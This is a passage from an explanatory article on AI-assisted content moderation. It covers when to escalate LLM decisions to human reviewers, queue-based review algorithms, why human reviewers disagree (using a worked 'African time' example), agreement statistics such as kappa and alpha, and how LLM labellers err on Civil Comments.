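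The other six LLMs tested on text do worse, with totals between roughly $128 and $164 by the same calculation. None of them beats always trusting the model, and none of the nine LLMs does on video. These totals also assume perfect reviewers. If reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, they would fail to correct about 10 of gpt-4o-mini's 100 caught errors and would overturn about 5 of its 48 escalated correct answers, raising its total to about $135. The test set also makes escalation look better, because the researchers removed many of the LLM's correct answers to balance the data, leaving about one answer in six wrong. If errors are rarer in live traffic, a larger share of escalations will be needless.

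Cheaper reviews change the result. With a ratio of 0.05 and the same reviewer error rate, the meta-model's 148 escalations would reduce the total cost to about $61, less than half the cost of trusting the LLM. Using the single signal would cost about $82. A platform with cheap reviews or expensive mistakes therefore has good reason to try this method.

Bachar and colleagues published a check on how the result varies with the cost ratio, but it is inconclusive. With the number of errors and reviews fixed, total cost has to rise as reviews become more expensive, but their figures for gpt-4o-mini fall from 78 at a ratio of 0.4 to 38 at 0.64, then rise to 178 at 0.9. The 38 matches the dollar cost in the main results, although this table is supposed to give costs as multiples of the cost of a mistake.

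### Why an LLM's confidence misleads

A simpler method is to escalate whenever the LLM's reported confidence is low. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Asking the LLM to reason before it answers often improves the answers but can make its confidence less useful. Bachar and colleagues tried prompts that required three steps of reasoning. The models became more confident but not better calibrated, and the researchers left these prompts out of their reported results.

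Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in the classifiers they trained at Meta with reinforcement learning, whose scores bunched near 0 and 1. They attribute this to the reasoning, which usually states the conclusion before the model writes its label. Once the text says that a post breaks the policy, "true" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. The score then measures whether the label matches the reasoning rather than whether the reasoning is right. The bunching also makes thresholds difficult to set. If nearly every item scores 0.01 or 0.99, there is no middle band to send to reviewers, and moving a threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 changes almost nothing.

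Their remedy is to have the model reason about the same item several times, with some randomness, and average the scores. If four attempts give 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.02, the average is about 0.75, which reflects an argument that appeared only in the last attempt. On one Meta task, averaging four samples raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 compared with a single answer produced without randomness, and 32 samples did no better. A single random sample had already raised recall by 0.03, so averaging added only about 0.02 and quadrupled the cost of running the model.

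A change to the prompt helped much more on a different task. The model made a first decision, answered specific questions, such as whether the content contained a link, and then made a final decision. With nine in ten automatic removals required to be right (90% precision), this raised the share of violations caught (recall) from 5% to 59%. The comparison covers only one task, so the gain may be larger or smaller on others.

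Calibration also varies widely between current models. Yadav compared 14 LLMs on 56 comments, measuring the average gap between a model's stated probability of toxicity and the share of people who called the comment toxic. The gap was about 0.05 for the best GPT-5 models and 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the older Opus 4.8. With so few comments the ranking is rough, but a platform that replaces its LLM should recheck its thresholds.

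### Uncertain for whom?

Yadav's main experiment used 142,658 public comments and a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of people had called it toxic. The model's confidence did not help identify the comments that people disagreed about (AUROC 0.46, slightly worse than chance). Its confidence was often highest on sarcasm and coded language, where people were split.

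Yet the same confidence was the best practical guide to which comments were worth reviewing. Yadav attributes this to a coincidence. The model's scores were so inflated that a comment scoring 0.5 had only about a 24% chance of being toxic. With a cost of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment and 1 for removing a harmless one, removal has the lower expected cost once that chance exceeds about 17%. Escalating comments that scored near 0.5 therefore selected ones close to this threshold. A different cost ratio, or a correction to the scores, could end the coincidence. Yadav recommends correcting the scores first and then escalating the items with the highest expected cost, which did equally well in the experiment and doesn't depend on the coincidence.

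Finding disputed comments needs a different signal. Yadav asked the model separately whether each comment was obscene, threatening, insulting and so on, and measured how uncertain it was across the six answers. Using this measure raised the AUROC for finding disputed comments from 0.46 to 0.75, but escalating comments by it reduced costs no more than escalating them at random. If people are evenly split over a comment, removing it costs 0.5 in Yadav's model, the same as a review, so reviewing it saves nothing.

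Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for disputed comments by giving the same LLM five sets of instructions, each prioritizing one of harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each version decided whether to keep a comment and explained why. The researchers then sorted comments by whether at least four versions agreed and by how similar their explanations were. People disagreed most about comments where the versions gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. On 1,000 comments, this sorting had an AUROC of 0.72 for finding the most disputed quarter, against 0.61 for one model's stated confidence. When all five versions had the same instructions, the sorting lost its advantage over a simpler measure of how much the explanations differed.

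The two methods have not been equally reliable. Wawer and Chudziak took their comments from a public hate speech dataset on which Yadav's six questions had failed, with an AUROC of 0.52, although the two studies used different samples and measures of disagreement. Their method takes five LLM calls per comment, and fewer than four of the five versions agreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments. A platform with few reviewers could not send them all of these comments and would still have to rank them.

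A platform therefore has to decide what it wants from escalation before choosing a signal. To reduce costly mistakes, it should escalate cases by expected cost. If it wants people to make the contested judgements, it needs a measure of disagreement and should expect to pay for reviews that don't reduce the cost of mistakes.

### Letting the queue set the threshold

The cost rule uses a fixed cost for each review, but each review also delays the cases behind it, and it delays more of them when the queue is longer. Lykouris and Weng accounted for this in an algorithm called BACID ("balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay").

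The algorithm sorts posts into types according to features that software can see. For each type it knows how harmfulness is distributed, how long posts stay in view and how quickly reviewers can handle them. When a post arrives, the system goes through these steps:

1. It makes a provisional decision, removing the post if posts of its type are harmful on average and keeping it otherwise.
2. It works out the expected loss from leaving that decision unreviewed. This is the average loss per period from wrong decisions on that type, multiplied by the number of periods for which people will see the post.
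3. It multiplies this loss by a fixed weight and compares the result with the number of posts of the same type already waiting. If the weighted loss is at least as large, the post joins the queue. Otherwise the provisional decision stands.
4. Whenever a reviewer is free, it multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. The reviewer gets the oldest post from the type with the highest result.
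5. If the reviewer disagrees with the provisional decision, the system reverses it.

Suppose the content is text posts and videos, and each item stays in view for 200 periods. Text posts are equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good per period, so any provisional decision loses 0.5 per period on average. Videos are harmful 95% of the time, so removing them all loses only 0.05. The algorithm sets the weight at 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime, which is 1/20 here. Multiplying the loss over 200 periods by this weight gives 5 for a text post and 0.5 for a video. The system therefore admits a text post for review when no more than five text posts are waiting, and a video only when no other video is waiting. Nearly everything uncertain gets a review on a quiet day, but the same post may not get one on a busy day.

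Lykouris and Weng measure performance by regret, the extra loss per period compared with a benchmark policy chosen with advance knowledge of arrivals and staffing. They begin with two simple policies in an example where one post arrives every period and a reviewer needs two periods on average to review one. Sending nothing to review leaves the reviewer idle, while sending everything builds a queue that keeps growing until posts go out of view before anyone reaches them. Under both policies, regret grows in proportion to how long posts stay in view. In the worst case, this also holds for any fixed threshold that sends only some posts to review.

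BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of that time. If posts stay in view 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on its regret rises tenfold, while the regret of the simple policies can rise a hundredfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no rule that follows a fixed procedure without randomness can improve on the square root in every case. The weight in step 3 achieves this rate by shrinking as lifetimes grow, so if posts stay in view four times as long, the queue the system allows only doubles.

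In a simulation of 500,000 periods, staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. The BACID algorithm kept regret close to zero and beat five other policies, including one that adjusted to changes in arrivals and staffing but ignored the length of the queue. This is good evidence for taking queue length into account, though only in an invented setting with two types of post. The simulation also gave the algorithm the true distribution of harmfulness for each type, which a real platform has to learn from its reviewers.

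### Reserving reviews for learning

A natural way to learn these distributions is to be optimistic about how useful a review will be. The system assumes the largest loss consistent with the data so far, sends posts for review on that basis, and corrects its estimate as labels come in. Lykouris and Weng show how this approach can fail here, although it works well in many similar problems.

In their example, text posts are again evenly split between good and harmful, and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay in view much longer, so their queue is always longer, and reviewers always take the next case from it and never review a video. With no labels for videos, the system estimates their average harm at zero and keeps them all. It has no evidence of the mistake because it has labels only for the items it chose to have reviewed. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, videos made up 40% of arrivals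 after an initial stretch, and none were reviewed under the optimistic rule.

The improved version, OLBACID, adds a second queue for learning. A post enters this queue when the data still leave real doubt about whether posts of its type are harmful or harmless on average. The queue holds only one post at a time, so it uses little of the reviewers' capacity, but that post goes to the next available reviewer, ahead of all others. In the same simulation, the system learned early that videos were mostly harmful and began to remove them.

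Learning adds to the regret at first, but this addition shrinks towards zero as the system runs, leaving the same square-root growth as before. The number of reviews reserved for learning grows only with the logarithm of time, so they become rare as the system gathers labels. A third version, for platforms with a very large number of types, groups types that take about equally long to review and uses features they share, so the system can learn about other types from a label for one.

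The reserved reviews go to types of post whose harmfulness the system is still uncertain about. Lykouris and Weng assume that the distribution of harm within each type never changes. If a harmless type became harmful after the system was no longer uncertain about it, the learning queue would not detect the change, but a random audit sample could.

They also assume that reviewers are always right, and they list imperfect reviewers as an open question. If reviewers in their example were wrong 10% of the time, reviewing a text post would still reduce the chance of a mistake from 50% to 10%. But removing every video is wrong only 5% of the time, so letting reviewers overrule the system on videos would double the number of mistakes. Reviewers would still mark about 86% of videos as harmful, which is enough for the system to learn correctly that most of them are. However, the algorithm uses each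 review both as a label and as the final decision on the post. A platform with fallible reviewers might do better to learn from a single reviewer's label without letting it reverse a more reliable decision.

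## Why reviewers disagree

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a teasing speech for a colleague's leaving party, and mentions that the colleague, Emeka, is Nigerian and usually late. The answer includes the line "It took us six years to learn that Emeka was never late. He was on African time." The company's policy forbids content that "demeans people because of their ethnicity or nationality". One reviewer labels the answer a violation and another passes it. They could disagree for several reasons, and what the company should do depends on the reason.

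### Vague rules and missing context

The two reviewers may disagree because they interpret the word "demeans" differently. One takes it to cover any joke that relies on a stereotype, the other only jokes that express contempt, and both can reasonably say they followed the rule. Adding a sentence about friendly teasing to the policy would probably help them label such jokes the same way.

Written criteria seem to help reviewers agree. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), annotators labelled 400 tweets from a public dataset of offensive language. Their chance-corrected agreement was only moderate without criteria, but with criteria it was almost perfect for some pairs, though not all. Practice may help too. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a project in which people who knew Myanmar's politics, but were not necessarily hate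 speech experts, labelled posts in pairs. Their average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they can look high simply because hate speech is rare.

Finer labels give reviewers more boundaries to disagree about. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people judged whether a language model had corrected its answer in 25 cases. They agreed on 84% of cases with two labels and 68% with five, and the paper attributes the disagreement to the written rubric rather than the readers. The gap is four answers, and some of it is arithmetic, because merging labels can never lower raw agreement.

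Reviewers' labels can also conflict because policies change. If the company bans ethnic stereotypes on Tuesday, a reviewer who passed Emeka's speech on Monday and one who flags it on Wednesday have both applied the rules correctly, but their labels conflict in the training data. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) tracked the rules of Reddit communities by saving them every week or two. Most edits changed only punctuation or capital letters, but in a few cases moderators added rules that would alter decisions.

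Better wording cannot supply facts that the reviewer never sees. For example, the user may have said earlier in the conversation that Emeka is her cousin and makes this joke himself, or that she wants to humiliate him. Bachar and colleagues tested a system that lets an LLM report missing evidence, but those reports do not measure how often missing context makes human reviewers disagree.

Even a full transcript can leave the tone of a message unclear. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one of 990 conversations in DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. The user says they are fine, the chatbot says it is glad, and the user answers "Yes". The chatbot then replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason. The reply could be considerate or sulky, and the few short lines before it don't show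 which.

### More than one fair reading

Some content stays ambiguous even when the rule is clear and the reviewer has the whole conversation. "African time" can be an affectionate in-joke or an old insult that calls Africans lazy. One Nigerian might laugh at it while another at the same party does not.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found a similar problem when three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labelled 3,565 tweets by sentiment. Comparing the annotators in pairs, they counted 1,448 disagreements between "negative" and "neutral". The next most common confusion, between "positive" and "neutral", occurred 420 times. The researchers attribute the confusion between "negative" and "neutral" to indirect and ironic political comment, in which a statement of fact can also be a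 criticism. Labelling sentiment is a different task from moderation, but a reviewer who reads Emeka's speech has the same difficulty with a line that is harmless if taken literally.

### Who the reviewer is

Which reading comes to mind first depends partly on the reviewer. A reviewer in Lagos may have heard the phrase from her own relatives, while one in Manila may never have heard it and may take it as a plain claim about Africans.

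Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tried to separate the effects of people's identities on their ratings from the effects of their beliefs. In their first study, 641 people in the US rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five with swearwords. The raters then answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs.

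Raters who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Black raters found the posts slightly more offensive than white raters did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, compared with about 1% for race in this mostly white sample.

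Part of that correlation is close to automatic, because someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. The scale measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts is a question about why there is no white history month. The link with racist beliefs also appeared in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters were more likely than others to rate African American English and swearing as toxic, so they were not simply more lenient.

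Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of study to chatbots in *DICES Dataset*. They used a second set of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each of 123 US raters judged every conversation, and the researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work. The other 104 answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made that rater's rating "unsafe". About 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

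An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five checked the label. The ordinary raters' majority label differed from the expert's on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The experts, who also write the guidelines for raters, seem to have applied a stricter standard or noticed violations that others missed, since random carelessness would not produce such lopsided disagreement. The 34% figure would not apply to everyday traffic, because the researchers chose difficult conversations.

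Newer work confirms that identity matters, but the differences between groups are modest. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed how 16,221 Americans judged 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They compared people who had seen the same comments, and adjusted for age, education and politics. Women wanted 33% of comments removed and men 30%, so knowing a reviewer's sex would hardly help predict how they would label a particular comment. Asian respondents wanted 39% removed, Black respondents 35% and Hispanic respondents 33%, all more than white respondents did.

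Small differences can add up over many decisions. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators in which one randomly chosen member decided each comment. When they raised the share of men from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity that women perceived fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, with all four realistic teams they tried, including one that matched the US population. The simulations were based on people's own opinions, and reviewers who apply a detailed policy might differ less, as might a team whose members check each other's work.

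Experience and politics also contribute to disagreement. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling content toxic, while those who had witnessed it had 0.78 times the odds. If someone would otherwise call 30% of comments toxic, those ratios correspond to about 39% and 25%. The lower odds among witnesses could matter for reviewers, who see toxic content at work, but the participants were not moderators and reported their experiences only after labelling. In 2026, *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* extended the work on beliefs to several countries, using versions of one hateful post that differed only in the group targeted.

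*BiasX* (2023) reports that more liberal participants in a moderation experiment matched the reference labels more often than more conservative ones. The more liberal participants may have been better at the task, or they may have shared the outlook of the people who made the reference labels.

### Strictness, and the same reviewer on another day

Two reviewers can both find Emeka's speech mildly demeaning and still label it differently, because one flags even mildly demeaning speech and the other flags only speech that is worse. In Chen and Lee's data, women wanted more comments removed than men did, and Asian respondents wanted more removed than white respondents did, although neither women nor Asian respondents rated the comments as more toxic.

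*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports a clear case of annotators differing in strictness. A new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatizing, while two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Agreement among the three was 39%, compared with 62% among the experienced annotators in the previous round. The new annotator and the one who marked 30.0% must have disagreed on at least 36.7% of items, even if they would have ranked all the items in the same order.

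A reviewer can be strict on one question and lenient on another, so measuring each reviewer's strictness once may not be enough to correct for it. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) had four raters assess chatbots' replies to a user with worsening delusions. One rater gave consistently higher scores for how far the chatbot had recognized the problem, averaging 2.47 when the others averaged 2.09 to 2.21. But on a yes-or-no question about referral, that rater said yes in 16% of cases, while another said yes in 38% and a third in 6%.

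Reviewers also disagree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key* (2023, revised 2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 people label 50 short texts as offensive or not, then label them again two weeks later. On average, the labellers gave the same answer 74.4% of the time. Even in a grammar exercise, where they had to decide whether a word referred to anything, the figure was only 80.5%.

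Two different people agreed on the offensive-language texts 68.3% of the time, about 6 percentage points less often than one person agreed with herself. The two rates would have been equal if the annotators had been interchangeable, so lasting differences between people account for only about 6 of the 32 percentage points of disagreement. The rest would remain even if every annotator had the same views. The sample was small and the researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so the proportion may be different in an ordinary queue. Still, the result seriously qualifies the studies of identity, because if a company compared single labels from a Black reviewer and a white one, most of the disagreement it found would be noise.

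### When clear violations become rare

A reviewer's standard can also shift with the mix of cases. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 48 students whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. For half the students, the share of faces from the more threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 faces. These students began to see threats in faces they would earlier have called harmless. The other students saw a steady mix, and their judgments did not change.

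In another experiment, 84 students approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. They then rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching. Simpler experiments with blue and purple dots produced the same effect. When blue dots became rarer, people called more of the borderline dots blue, even when the researchers told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

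If reviewers behave like these students, Emeka's speech might pass in a week full of slurs and fail in a quiet one. Improving the classifier could make reviewers more lenient, because it would send them fewer harmless items, and a reviewer who sees violations all day may stop noticing mild ones.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this effect on content moderators, and other laboratory studies suggest the opposite. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) found that people often miss road hazards when they are rare. People searching medical images for disease also tend to miss more of it, and raise fewer false alarms, when it is rare.

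According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, feedback may determine which effect dominates. The paper describes earlier work on the question and tests it on images of blood cells. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 results, found that the shift rarity causes in visual search was larger when people were told whether they were right. Most moderators seldom learn whether a decision was right, which suggests that their situation is closer to that of Levari's students. If a company mixed gold-set items into the queue and immediately showed reviewers whether they had judged them correctly, it might push them towards missing violations instead.

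The type of task probably matters too. The reviewer can see Emeka's joke and only has to decide whether it counts as a violation, which is more like judging a research proposal than searching an X-ray for a tumour. Finding one dangerous request in a long conversation is more like the X-ray search, because the reviewer can miss it. Few of the experiments in the meta-analysis used a prevalence below 1%, so they are a poor guide to a random audit sample in which 0.1% of items break the policy.

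### Fatigue, speed and order

A tired reviewer might pass Emeka's speech to clear the queue. But much of the evidence on fatigue comes from other kinds of labelling. In the Setswana project, chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Two of the three annotators began giving the same label many times in a row, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

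Yet the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the annotators worked. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the annotators were students and that the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines. But all three labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, so they may well have been sitting together. Although the software hid their labels from each other, they could still have talked, and some of the decline could be a change from joint to independent work.

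Speed had no clear link with agreement in that project. The annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, well before agreement fell sharply. Aroyo and colleagues, however, treated very fast ratings as a sign of careless work when deciding which raters to drop.

In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) found that people took longer to choose between posts when the important differences between them had been removed. This suggests that a 30-second limit might not affect obvious cases but would cut short reviewers' thinking on a borderline one such as Emeka's speech. Davidson did not test whether such a limit causes mistakes.

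Moderators can be more likely to judge a headline true if they have seen it before. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 199 employees of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, most of them in India and the Philippines. The moderators rated how interesting 16 COVID-19 headlines were and, after doing something else, judged the accuracy of those 16 and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, asking them to judge accuracy when they first saw the headlines removed the effect for false ones.

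The effect is small, and the moderators were judging facts rather than applying a policy. It matters most for people who review misinformation, since they see the same false claims repeatedly. This experiment can't show whether a reviewer who sees "African time" for the fifth time in a week finds it more acceptable.

In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study, the rarity of disease in one set of skin images affected decisions about the next set. If moderators behave the same way, a reviewer who moves from terrorist content to chatbot answers could keep applying the standard used for the first queue. Seeing a model's verdict before deciding can also make a reviewer more likely to agree with it.

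### Error or information

Companies that score reviewers against a gold set count any label that differs from it as a mistake. There is a good case for this, since a user's post should get the same treatment whoever reviews it, and a written policy is supposed to ensure that. Many disagreements also don't come from differing points of view, as the people who contradicted themselves after two weeks showed.

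*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) objects that gold sets and agreement scores both assume a single correct label, which hate speech may not always have. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that when two or more answers are plausible, developers should keep the variation because it is informative. Suppose eight of ten reviewers pass Emeka's speech, and the two who object are the only Nigerians on the team. A majority vote records "does not violate" and discards the Nigerian reviewers' objections, which are the most useful information in the ten reviews.

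The two sides disagree partly because one is judging whether the content breaks the rule and the other is judging whom it harms. A more precise policy would make the reviewers agree, but only because the policy team had chosen between the readings for them. A label can be correct under a rule that serves some users badly. If the policy banned the phrase outright, every reviewer could apply the rule correctly, and Nigerian users would still lose a joke they make about themselves.

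| Case | How to treat the disagreement |
|---|---|
| The policy bans home addresses, and one reviewer overlooks an address in the answer | As an error, because anyone can check it |
| One reviewer applies last month's policy | As an error in the new label, though the reviewer's older labels may have been right |
| One reviewer sees only the last message | As neither, until both have seen the conversation |
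| Emeka's speech, under a rule against "demeaning" content | As information, because the rule leaves the harm to the reader's judgement |
| Emeka's speech, under a rule against all ethnic stereotypes | As an error if a reviewer passes it, though objections may still be a reason to change the rule |
| A reviewer reverses a decision after two weeks, with no new facts | As noise, unless the reviewer can explain the change |

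Huang (2025), in *Content moderation by LLM*, makes a similar distinction. He argues that moderation should be accurate, fast and transparent in easy cases, and should give reasons and let users take part in hard ones. Telling the cases apart is difficult. Abercrombie and colleagues expected each annotator to be consistent on matters of opinion and inconsistent on ambiguous texts. Two trained researchers tried to sort the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but their chance-corrected agreement for offensive language was only 0.26. Their final categories did not explain where annotators had disagreed with each other or been inconsistent themselves.

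A company could learn more by changing one thing at a time. If the two reviewers agree on Emeka's speech once both have read the whole conversation, the problem was missing context. If they agree once the policy mentions stereotypes, the rule was too vague. If they still disagree in the same way a month later, with the same facts and the same rule, they probably have different opinions.

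## Measuring agreement and settling on a label

To find out whether more context or a clearer policy has brought reviewers closer together, a company has to measure how often they agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that both reviewers label the same way. It looks too good when violations are rare. Suppose two people separately review the same 1,000 chatbot answers:

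| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| First reviewer passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agreed on 940 of the 1,000 answers, or 94%, but 920 of those were answers that neither flagged. The second reviewer flagged only 20 of the 50 answers that the first flagged.

### Agreement beyond chance

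Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers each flagged 5% of the answers at random, both would flag 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) and both would pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so they would agree on 90.5% of the answers by chance.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

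Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The two reviewers disagree on 6% of the answers. Two labels drawn at random from all 2,000 would differ about 9.5% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.37. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha also works with more than two people, missing labels and ratings on a scale. This makes it useful for a queue in which different people see different items.

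Kappa is low here because chance agreement is already high when violations are rare. If half the answers were violations and the reviewers still disagreed on 60 answers, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.88. Now suppose each reviewer flags ten answers, with no overlap. They agree on 98% of the answers, but kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports similar values from comparing LLM judges with people who labelled coding agents' behaviour. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation and −0.01 and −0.02 for two much rarer ones.

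The low kappa in the table above reflects a real problem, although researchers often call such low values an artefact of the statistic. The reviewers agree on only 20 of the 80 answers that either of them flagged. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, calculates chance agreement differently and gives 0.93 for the same table. For one model's decisions on one dataset, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.39 but an average AC1 of 0.75. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports percentage agreement alongside the corrected figures. Publishing all four counts would be better, because readers could then calculate any of these statistics.

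Rarity also makes kappa imprecise. In a sample of 100 answers with the same proportions as the table, changing one disputed label to a flag would raise kappa from 0.37 to 0.52. When two people coded 100 randomly chosen survey responses for *The As-If Machine* (2026), their kappa was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.96.

None of these statistics shows whether the labels are right. If two reviewers both believe that a ban on ethnic stereotypes covers only slurs, they will both pass the speech about Emeka, and their agreement will be perfect. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) therefore use kappa to check whether reviewers are consistent and a gold set labelled by experts to check whether they are correct. Consistent but incorrect labels suggest a shared misunderstanding, which calls for retraining on that part of the policy.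 A low kappa suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training has not worked.

### What safety datasets report

A common convention treats an alpha of 0.80 or more as reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative, according to *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026). Recent safety datasets often fall below 0.80. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether a chatbot's answer showed a particular violation. They agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

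For *CourtGuard* (2026), three people labeled nine sets of chatbot answers under a published safety policy, with an average kappa of 0.79. Two sets show how much kappa depends on the mix of labels. The three were unanimous on 92% of answers in one set and 93% in the other, but kappa was 0.53 in the first and 0.89 in the second. Those figures imply that the rarer label made up about 6% of labels in the first set and about a third in the second.

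Agreement is usually lower on material chosen because it is difficult. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts that a strong automated filter had misjudged. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people per item checked an LLM's labels. They confirmed 88.1% of the labels on basic queries but only 72.6% on responses written to fall near the policy's boundary. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that pairs of human moderators agreed on 83% to 92% of rudeness labels for Bluesky posts. That range is not corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with kappa values.

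### An LLM as one more rater

The same Bluesky study found that LLMs agreed with the platform's own moderation service on 84% to 91% of rudeness labels, about as often as people agreed with each other. Comparing these rates treats the LLM as one more rater. This is fairer than counting every disagreement with a human label as the LLM's mistake, because a second person would also have disagreed with some of those labels. In *EUDAIMONIA*, for example, kappa between the LLM and people was 0.71, slightly below the 0.76 between people.

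Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared agreement among people with agreement between people and LLMs on 14 political science tasks. The three researchers and 13 LLMs labelled 100 texts per task from the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and agreement between them and each LLM except the oldest was between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha fell to 0.28, and the LLMs' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

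The LLMs also had trouble with the same texts as the people. On the seven more reliable tasks, they matched one person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when those two were split. This is good evidence that some apparent LLM errors come from unclear texts or instructions. But the researchers had deliberately not trained or practised together, so a trained team would probably set a higher standard for the LLMs.

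An acceptable overall agreement score can also hide a category in which the LLM is usually wrong. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person and an automated judge sorted 105 chatbot responses by how the chatbot had handled the request, with a kappa of 0.56. The judge agreed with the person on 35 of the 38 responses that the person had labelled as compliance, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help.

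### LLM labellers on Civil Comments

An LLM's errors can follow a pattern that changes the conclusions people draw from its labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) tested this on 1,251,487 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of readers' comments on news sites. The gold label was "toxic" if at least half of a comment's raters, usually four people, had called it toxic. By this rule, 7.6% of the comments were toxic.

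The study tested seven LLMs, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet labelled a sample of 60,668 comments. For a human comparison, the study picked one rater at random for each comment and compared their label with the majority label of the other raters.

| Labeller | Share flagged | Kappa | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 22.3% | 0.25 | 65.1% | 18.8% |
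| Sonnet (sample) | 27.1% | 0.23 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Sonnet, flagging only its highest-rated comments (sample) | 7.5% | 0.33 | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| One human rater | 10.0% | 0.43 | 59.5% | 6.5% |

A single person agreed with the crowd more closely than any of the LLMs did. Haiku found slightly more of the toxic comments than that person but was almost three times as likely to flag a harmless one. About 78% of Haiku's flags were wrong by the crowd's standard.

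Many of these errors came from the word "you". Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". It flagged 12% of harmless comments with no second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%.

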